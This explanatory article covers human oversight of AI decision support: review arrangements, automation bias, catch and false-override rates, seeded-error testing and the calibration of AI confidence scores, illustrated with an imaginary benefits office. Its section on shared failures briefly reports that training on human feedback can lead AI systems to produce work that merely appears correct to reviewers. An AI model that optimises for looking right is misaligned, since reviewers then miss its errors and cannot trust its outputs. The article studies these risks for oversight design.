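# Human oversight of AI decision support: scored recommendations, drafts for approval and self-evaluated answers

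## The three arrangements and what the human decides in each

Decision support is software that helps a person reach a decision. It gathers and analyses information, and often proposes an answer. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort job applicants, and public bodies to assess claims for benefits. With artificial intelligence, it can also write the letter announcing a decision, or reply directly to the person who asked. Organisations that use it in these ways commonly keep people involved and expect them to stop the AI's errors from doing harm.

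Researchers and regulators call this human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. On their definition, oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone does not make it effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes, and that nobody should use the human to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

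How much a person can do depends on what the AI gives them and when. Three arrangements are common. A *scored recommendation* is a decision that the AI proposes to a human with a *confidence score*, a number for the chance that the proposal is correct. The human then makes the decision. A *draft for approval* is a text or analysis that the AI writes and an employee edits, approves or discards before it takes effect. A *self-evaluated answer* goes directly to the person who asked once the AI system has judged it good enough. The *reviewer* is whoever has the job of checking an output.

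### One office, three arrangements

An imaginary benefits office assesses 10,000 claims, writes 10,000 letters and answers 10,000 questions a month, and uses a different arrangement for each task.

A woman applies for housing support. The AI reads her form, payslips and bank statements, and sends a caseworker a proposal to refuse, with a score of 80%. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains such a score as the system's estimate of the probability that this one prediction is right, whereas accuracy describes the system's performance over many cases. The caseworker has the same documents, can phone the woman, and decides whether she is entitled to the money.

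The AI then drafts the letter telling her the decision, with the reasons and the deadline for an appeal. An employee reads it, changes it if necessary, and approves or discards it. The employee decides whether the letter may go out, which is a smaller question than whether the woman is entitled. A letter with the wrong deadline looks as finished as a correct one. Reading the letters takes the office 500 hours a month at three minutes each but about 83 at thirty seconds, so a manager who is short of staff has a reason to want them read faster.

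One evening, another claimant asks on the office's website whether savings count against housing support. The AI writes an answer, and a *grader*, a further step or a second model that evaluates answers before release, compares it with the office's rules. If the answer passes, the claimant reads it within seconds. If it fails, an employee takes over the question in the morning. If the grader holds back 800 of the 10,000 answers, employees handle those, and the other 9,200 go out without any employee reading them. The office decided about those 9,200 earlier, when somebody set the standard that an answer must meet.

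| | Scored recommendation (claims) | Draft for approval (letters) | Self-evaluated answer (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI hands over | A proposed decision and a confidence score | A finished letter | An answer that has passed the grader; failed answers go to an employee |
| When a human sees it | Before the decision | Before the letter leaves | The claimant sees it on release; employees see only held-back cases, unless the office samples the rest |
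| What the human does | Weighs the proposal against the file and decides the claim | Edits, approves or discards the text | The employee handles held-back cases; the claimant chooses whether to act on the answer |
| If the human does nothing | The claim stays undecided | The letter stays unsent | Passed answers go out anyway; held-back questions wait |
| Who is answerable | The office, and within it the caseworker who decided | The office, and within it the employee who approved | The office, and within it whoever set the standard for release |

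In principle, neglect can do little damage to claims and letters, because nothing leaves the office until an employee acts. But an employee with a full queue does act, and the quickest action is to accept what is on the screen. When accepting the AI's suggestion takes much less effort than raising a well-founded objection, acceptance becomes the default in practice, whatever the formal default is. According to the science news service idw, researchers at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed how to avoid such situations.

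It is also hard to say who is answerable. The office answers to the claimant in every case. Inside the office, putting someone's name on a decision means little if that person could not have changed the result. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that people carry the responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, raises the question of whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The law has its own tests of when human involvement counts.

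The office has at least tried to match its checks to the stakes. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. By that rule, it seems reasonable to assign a caseworker to every claim but not to routine questions. But routine questions can also have high stakes. If a man reads, wrongly, that his savings rule him out, he may never file a claim, and no caseworker will see the mistake.

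### Two readings of "self-evaluated"

The phrase "self-evaluated answer" can mean two things. In the sense defined above, the system grades its own answer, which gives the grader a chance to catch a mistake before release. But a service can also release whatever the AI writes and leave the person who asked to evaluate it afterwards, typically with a small-print warning to check important information. The benefits office might do both, running a grader and printing the warning. In either case, no employee reads the answer before it goes out.

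Leaving the evaluation to the asker is difficult because people ask about things they do not know, so they may be unable to judge the answer. The EDPS describes the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a British company whose chatbot gave health advice directly to patients of a National Health Service practice. In 2018 the healthcare regulator for England raised concerns about the chatbot's safety, including cases in which it had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients who cannot reliably tell a heart attack from indigestion may not notice such an error.

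### What each arrangement assumes of the reviewer

A scored recommendation makes sense only if the caseworker can weigh the score against the evidence, which requires access to the file, some idea of what a score of 80% means, and permission to disagree. The EDPS recommends confidence scores to help judge how reliable an output is, but its account of the Polish employment service shows how little the output matters when staff lack permission to disagree with it. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted Polish jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisors had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

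With a draft for approval, the office relies on an employee who is willing and able to read a finished text critically. Willingness depends partly on what the employer rewards. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Ability is a separate problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* the EDPS quotes, pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. An employee who no longer writes letters is in a similar position,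 and has also lost the practice that would have taught them to spot a bad one.

For self-evaluated answers, the benefits office needs employees only for the cases the system holds back, so oversight depends on the system holding back the right ones. The EDPS lists the belief that it will do so among the flawed assumptions about oversight. In its example, a welfare system should pass a case to a human when income records conflict with declared income, or when there is hardship that no document shows. But a system may fail to detect that a case is beyond its competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty will continue if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over. *AI Collaboration Modes*, a practitioner's guide published as a personal project, uses the term "silent failures" for errors that nothing flags. It advises organisations to delegate only once they have proven quality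 above 90%. If quality there means the share of correct answers, a system just above that threshold would still give the public close to 1,000 wrong answers a month.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. These fit the three arrangements fairly well. In *handover*, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, which is what the office wants for its 800 held-back questions. In *error detection*, the human finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them, as the reader of letters must. In *synergy*, the human corrects the wrong outputs and trusts the right ones, ideally so well that human and system together do better than either alone. A confidence score is meant to make this selective trust possible, so scored recommendations require the most of the reviewer, even though they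 look like the most cautious arrangement.

### Where the labels come from

Engineers were classifying machines by how much they leave to people long before these uses of AI. The classic scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from manual work to a machine that completes the entire task without human intervention. According to the summary in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), the levels in between differ in whether the machine suggests, recommends or decides, how it informs the human, and whether the human decides, approves or vetoes.

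Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that automation comes in types as well as levels. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and not in another. The claims system in the benefits office finds the documents and works out the woman's income by itself, and leaves only the decision to the caseworker. If it has missed a payslip, the caseworker starts from a wrong figure. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The caseworker who used to add up payslips now checks a total, which is a rather different task. Irons and colleagues call the scales contentious, in part because a level of automation does not describe how human and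 machine interact.

A shorter scale, with four steps, appears in the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, traces the scale to research in aviation. What separates the steps is the effect of the human's agreement, veto or silence:

- Human support: the system cannot act on its output, and the human uses or disregards it at will. Scored recommendations belong here.
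- Human in the loop: the system acts if the human agrees. A draft for approval fits this description if the letter goes out on the employee's click.
- Human on the loop: the system acts unless the human vetoes.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement.

By these definitions, a self-evaluated answer that passes its grader is out of the loop, since it reaches the claimant before any employee could veto it. It would be on the loop only if somebody watched the answers and could stop one in time. A score is not always just advice. In its slides on the scheme, the OECD (2022) classes a credit-scoring system, used by a bank employee on applicants who cannot opt out, as "on the loop". If the benefits office let every recommendation take effect after ten days unless a caseworker objected, caseworkers would see the same screen, but their job would be to veto recommendations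 rather than decide each case.

Another common set of terms is advisory, collaborative and delegated use. Scored recommendations are then advisory, drafts for approval collaborative and self-evaluated answers delegated, but writers use these words differently. *AI Collaboration Modes* counts any proposal that waits for explicit approval as advisory, which would include the letters, and keeps "collaborative" for work that goes back and forth. It also describes delegated use as "on the loop", whereas the OECD's definitions point to "out of the loop". Irons and colleagues also require collaboration to be a sustained exchange in which each round builds on the last, so an employee who reads a letter once and approves it is not collaborating. By contrast, *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) applies the word to a model in which the AI proposes options and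 humans make the final decision, which most others would call advisory. Li and colleagues use "peer collaborator" for an AI of equal standing, whose judgement some rule combines with the human's, for instance by taking whichever of the two is more confident. Because the labels vary, anyone comparing studies or products should check what happens when the human does not act.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

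*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself. For example, a driver might turn where the satnav directs without looking at the road signs. *Overreliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, as when a student lets a spellchecker change a scientist's surname to a common noun. *Underreliance* means rejecting an output that is right, as when a traveller dismisses a route planner's warning that a line is closed, goes to the station and finds no train.

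Automation bias concerns how a person makes a choice, while overreliance concerns how the choice turns out. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. The driver who ignores the signs and follows the satnav shows automation bias, but will usually get home because satnavs are usually right. A caseworker who studies every payslip does not show automation bias, but may still overrely on the system by accepting a wrong refusal because the one document that would have exposed the error is not in the file.

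The EDPS gives several reasons why people tend to defer to the system. Its output frames the choices before the reviewer has begun to think. The data may be so specialised that the reviewer feels unqualified to object. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation that later proves correct may also be held responsible. Conversely, people who find a system opaque may struggle to trust it even when it is right.

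Showing that a particular group of reviewers has automation bias is harder. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. The frequency alone does not prove it, since careful officers would also often follow a tool that is usually right. To distinguish them from officers who have stopped checking, one has to measure responses to wrong and right recommendations separately. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that they change into wrong ones.

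## When a human check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

Whether a human check leaves an office with fewer wrong decisions depends on the catch rate, the false override rate and how often the AI is wrong to begin with. Call these *c*, *f* and *e*. After review, some decisions are wrong because the AI got them wrong and the reviewer missed it. They make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of the total. Others are wrong because the AI got them right and the reviewer changed them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

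Final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The reviewer corrects errors in a share *ec* of cases and introduces errors in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The check therefore lowers the error rate only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means *e* must be above *f*/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose the AI in the benefits office proposes the wrong decision on 8% of claims, and caseworkers catch 60% of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct proposals. These rates are assumed, and real ones vary with the task. Of 10,000 claims, the AI gets 800 wrong. The caseworkers correct 480 of these and miss 320. They also wrongly change 184 of the 9,200 correct proposals. Together with the 320 missed errors, that makes 504 wrong decisions, down from 800 without the check.

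Now the office buys a better AI that is wrong on only 2% of claims, and keeps the same caseworkers. They correct 120 of the 200 errors and miss 80, but they also wrongly override 196 of the 9,800 correct proposals. The office ends up with 276 wrong decisions, compared with 200 without review. The break-even point for these caseworkers, above which their review reduces errors, is an AI error rate of 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. At a 2% error rate, the AI makes 49 correct proposals for every wrong one, so even a 2% false override rate adds more errors than the caseworkers remove.

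This can happen in practice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to tell lies from truth with the help of an AI that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right only 76% of the time. By the formula, they must have overturned at least 16% of the AI's correct answers, and about 27% if they also corrected all of its mistakes. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so they had little to add on this task.

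The break-even point treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, which they may not be. If missing one of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as making a correct proposal wrong, the break-even point falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%, and it makes sense to keep the caseworkers' review even with the better AI. Counting staff time makes review harder to justify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes it, in which review is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance that an output is wrong by more than the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error. With the original AI, review lowers the office's error rate from 8% to 5.04%, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does damage worth more than about 5.6 hours of work.

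### Why a more accurate AI is harder to check

In reality, the caseworkers' catch rate is linked to the AI's error rate, although the example so far has held the catch rate constant. Signal detection theory, a standard account in psychology of how people pick out a signal from noise, helps explain this link. Gaube and colleagues use it to describe how people monitor AI systems.

A caseworker's judgement can be modelled as a degree of unease about each proposal. On a suitable scale, her unease follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for correct proposals and 2.3 for wrong ones. The distance between the averages, 2.3, is her *sensitivity*, usually written *d*′, which measures how well she can tell wrong proposals from correct ones. She objects when her unease reaches a *threshold*. With a threshold of about 2.05, she objects to 60% of wrong proposals and 2% of correct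 ones, the rates assumed above.

She can move the threshold without becoming any better or worse at telling the proposals apart:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions left if the AI gets 800 wrong | Wrong decisions left if the AI gets 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (objects readily) | 79% | 6.7% | 783 | 697 |
| 2.05 (as assumed above) | 60% | 2% | 504 | 276 |
| 2.84 (objects rarely) | 30% | 0.2% | 583 | 163 |

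The best threshold depends on how rare errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, shows that if all mistakes are equally harmful, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least *k* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where *k* is the number of correct outputs per wrong one. That number is 11.5 for the office's first AI and 49 for its second. The 3.2% break-even point therefore applies to only one threshold. A caseworker who adapts her threshold to the better AI can still cut wrong decisions from 200 to 163, but to do so she has to let 70% of the AI's errors through. She could catch more errors without also spoiling more correct proposals only if her sensitivity improved, which might come from better evidence or more time.

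Checking less as the AI improves can therefore be sensible. Lijo (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Counting the Bandages*, using a model of a worker who searches AI drafts for defects. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the worker misses it. By Lijo's formula, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% are defective, but only about four if 2% are. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect, so the better AI saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the share of defective drafts that customers receive. Further improvement reduces that share only once fewer than 0.85% of the AI's drafts are defective, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

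The danger is trusting the AI more than it deserves. Lijo tested this with an AI as the reviewer, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it had the true error rate for the drafts. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

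People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance.

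The shift in threshold that theory predicts explains part of this, but attention also seems to suffer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could explain most of the extra misses in the group that rarely saw a T. Reading a claim file is a very different task, and the effect may be larger or smaller there, but a caseworker who has just approved forty correct proposals in a row could also easily lose focus.

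The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 people pairs of faces. Commercial face recognition software would wrongly match most of these pairs at some security setting. Reviewers caught fewer of the errors that remained at stricter settings, which had already removed the easy cases. Rarity cannot explain the drop, since nine of the twelve pairs each person saw showed two different people. Reviewers also caught errors from some algorithms better than errors from others, although the four algorithms performed comparably on their own. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate systems would therefore do well to test each one with its reviewers.

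*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The paper also notes that the number of errors can increase even when the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

### When the human and the AI fail on the same cases

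Multiplying the AI's error rate by that of a caseworker deciding alone gives the share of claims both would get wrong only if their errors are independent, meaning the caseworker is no more or less likely to be wrong on the claims the AI gets wrong. If each has an error rate of 8%, then with independent errors both would be wrong on 0.64% of claims, or 64 in 10,000.

Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are hard, and that the AI and the caseworker each get half of these wrong. They each get another 300 wrong among the 9,000 easy claims, so each is still wrong on 800. Even if neither influences the other, they will both be wrong on about 250 of the hard claims and ten of the easy ones. That is about 260 shared errors, four times as many as multiplying their overall error rates would give.

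The remaining claims would not all be decided correctly either. On a yes-or-no decision, the caseworker and the AI would disagree about 1,080 claims, and the AI would be right in half of those. Somebody still has to work out which to believe, and a caseworker who always backs her own judgement would still make her original 800 errors.

Software engineers have met the same problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Difficult inputs are one cause of shared failures. Another is documents missing from the file, which mislead both the AI and the caseworker.

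Training an AI on human feedback can make human checks less effective. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), such training optimises the AI's work to appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors resemble those that people miss. If a developer rewards letters that employees approve, for example, the resulting system may make mistakes that employees are unusually likely to miss.

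Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals audit how much clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's. Clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators compare both with a reference standard. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0%, only the AI on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% overlap in the example is 2.1 times that.

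The calculation is simple, but the audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, rejecting a tool if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times what independence predicts. If the hospital also requires the whole confidence interval to fall below that threshold, then at the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

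Human and AI errors that are independent in an audit may be correlated in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. An AI is a poor check on a clinician's answer it has already seen, and clinicians are also a poor check on the AI if they defer to it.

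Adding more reviewers has the same weakness. Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgements by majority vote, seven to an image. This generally reduced errors, but when 10% of cells were cancerous, the majority missed even more cancers than the average student did. If most people miss a particular kind of case, a majority vote will tend to miss it too. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) formalises the underlying point. In its model, asking a human is worthwhile to the extent that their answer adds information that is relevant to the outcome and that the AI's output does not already predict.

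### Measuring the reviewer

An office that wants to use the formula must measure *c* and *f* for its own reviewers. One method is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners get immediate feedback when they find it, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

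A test made up only of errors would give full marks to a reviewer who objected to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring how often people wrongly object to them. It also reports that when the test's designers instructed an AI to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, the AI refused and sometimes revealed the plan, so they had to insert the errors afterwards with code.

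Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones. Twelve experts rated their agreement with each score, then decided whether to revise their own. Given one planted error and one sound score, the agreement ratings would identify the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure measures how well the experts noticed errors, but the catch rate also depends on whether they acted on what they noticed, so Dong and colleagues measured revisions separately.

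Seeded errors also change the behaviour they are used to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added extra targets to a search task and gave people feedback on them. In one experiment, detection of the real, rare targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, so the catch rate during a test may be better than the rate on ordinary days. In another experiment, people searched for two different targets, and detection did not improve for the one that was never seeded. If the benefits office seeds its letters only with wrong deadlines, its employees may become good at finding wrong deadlines, but the office won't learn how they handle wrong reasons.

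A second method uses real errors. A caseworker decides a random sample of claims from the files, without seeing the AI's proposal or a colleague's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. The office can then estimate *e*, *c* and *f* together. The drawback is that the caseworker must decide every sampled case in full. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve experienced graders oversaw an AI that marked student tests. Most began by regrading every answer and afterwards described this as inefficient. Real errors are also scarce. A sample of 500 claims would contain about 40 errors by the office's first AI, but only about ten by the second.

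Neither method reveals an error that nobody could see from the file, so the office also needs to look at later outcomes. Appeals are the easiest to collect but give a lopsided picture, because a claimant who was wrongly paid has no reason to appeal. Audits give a better picture. In the US food-aid programme SNAP, for example, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month, interview the households again and gather new evidence.

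Whichever method the office uses, small samples give imprecise estimates. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. If they catch 300 of 500, the interval narrows to between 56% and 64%. The false override rate needs even more care because it applies to many more cases. If caseworkers wrongly override four of 200 correct proposals, the estimate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 5%. Even if the catch rate were known to be exactly 60%, the break-even point could then lie between 1.3% and 7.7%. On that evidence, the office could be only barely confident that its caseworkers improve on an AI that is wrong 8% of the time.

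Showing that an AI needs no checking also takes a large sample. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the AI is below that rate would require auditing 352 drafts and finding no defects.

Many organisations will already have the override rate, which is easier to obtain but hard to interpret on its own. Suppose caseworkers in each of two offices change 100 of 10,000 AI proposals, and 80 of those changes correct an error while 20 introduce one. In the first office the AI made 100 errors, so the caseworkers caught 80% of them and 40 decisions are wrong after review. In the second the AI made 800 errors, so they caught 10% and 740 decisions are wrong. The override rate is 1% in both offices, and a manager who saw only that figure could conclude either that the AI is excellent or that the staff are inattentive.

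To tell these apart, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and tracking the catch rate on seeded errors over time. The comparison puts an upper limit on the share of errors caseworkers catch. If the AI is wrong on 8% of claims and caseworkers override it on only 1%, they catch at most one error in eight, even if every override is right. A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because the overrides may be wrong.

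### A forecast that depends on the reviewer

SNAP is also an example of planning without these measurements. The programme helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which could cost some over a billion dollars a year.

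*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates ways of catching errors before benefits are paid. After a caseworker calculates the benefit, an AI reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies for an experienced reviewer. The main version assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. A combined approach also uses a statistical risk score to set the order in which reviewers check the flagged cases and then search the unflagged ones.

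In the data, 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) start at or above 6%. How many get below it depends on how well the reviewers do:

| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with AI flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The share of visible errors removed is the share the AI flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers correct. If the AI flags 80% of visible errors and reviewers correct 60% of those, 48% of visible errors are removed, compared with 64% in the main version and 80% with perfect reviewers. With flags alone, the result depends more on which kinds of error the AI can detect, and changing that assumption moves it between 14 and 27 jurisdictions. With the combined approach, the reviewers' correction rate matters slightly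 more. Reviewers may still find an error in a case the AI didn't flag, but flagged cases get no further search, so any error reviewers fail to correct there remains.

The simulation leaves out false overrides, since it assumes that reviewers spend five minutes on each false flag and then dismiss it. This omission probably has little effect on the count of errors. Of 1,000 flags, 800 would be real, and reviewers who corrected 60% of those would remove 480 errors. Even if they wrongly acted on all 200 false flags, they would add only 200. Reviewers stay far above the break-even point because they check only places where an error is likely, provided that the AI's flags are as accurate as Chohlas-Wood assumes.

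The public data exclude households found to be ineligible, so the starting error rates are also generally a few percentage points below the official ones, which may make the 6% line easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood presents the 80% correction rate as a plausible assumption and recommends pilots to measure how accurately reviewers resolve flags in their normal work. A state that plans for 80% and gets 60% could be one of the two that no longer get below the 6% line, and could owe at least 5% of its benefit costs.

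## How a confidence score is made and how reviewers use it

The flags in the SNAP simulation helped because they sent reviewers to cases where errors were likely. A confidence score could do the same for the benefits office, whose caseworkers would then check the claims with low scores and leave alone those where they do more harm than good. This works only if the AI's mistakes get low scores, which depends partly on how the system produces its scores.

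### Three ways to make a score

Some systems are classifiers, which sort cases into fixed categories such as "entitled" and "not entitled". A classifier computes a probability for each category, and the software shows the highest one as the score. In *As Confidence Aligns*, for example, Li and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They displayed its probabilities directly as confidence scores.

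The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing forces the number to match how often such answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

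A model's internal values may be a better guide than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence hardly follows it. A simpler signal is the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, this separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that customers of commercial models often cannot see such internal values, so an office that uses one of these models may have to rely on its stated confidence.

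A system can also score an answer by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answer each question 20 times. If 17 of the 20 answers to a multiple-choice question agree, the score is 85%. For free text, the researchers first grouped answers that meant the same thing. This method needs 20 times as much computing as a single answer. It measures consistency, which is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a model that misreads a savings rule the same way every time would score 100%.

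### How far off the scores are

A score is calibrated if, of the claims scored 90%, about 90% are correct. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its outputs into bands by score. In each band they compare the average score, *s*, with the share of outputs that were correct, *a*. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the band:

ECE = sum over all bands of (*m*/*n*) × |*a* − *s*|

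Here *m* is the number of outputs in the band and *n* the number overall. Suppose the AI in the benefits office gives only three different scores:

| Band | Claims | Score shown | Actually correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Middling | 2,000 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Low | 1,000 | 78% | 58% | 20 | 2.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.1% | 92% | | ECE = 4.1 |

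On the 1,000 hardest claims, the score overstates the AI's accuracy by 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) across all claims is only 4.1 points because most of them are easy ones on which the AI is almost always right.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, they gave an average chance of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test than those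 that do not. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, so a buyer cannot assume that a new model has better scores than an old one.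 The questions were deliberately awkward, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and performance on routine claims could look quite different.

If the office knows the correct outcome for enough past claims, for example from the audited sample described earlier, it can correct the scores. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the common methods. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a corrected one. *Isotonic regression* fits any curve that never falls as the raw score rises, which is more flexible but more likely to pick up chance patterns in a small sample. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Two of the studies measured the ECE before and after correction:

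| Source of the score | Task | ECE as produced (points) | Lowest ECE after correction (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Forecasting rain | 8.9 | 0.8 | Nizri and colleagues |
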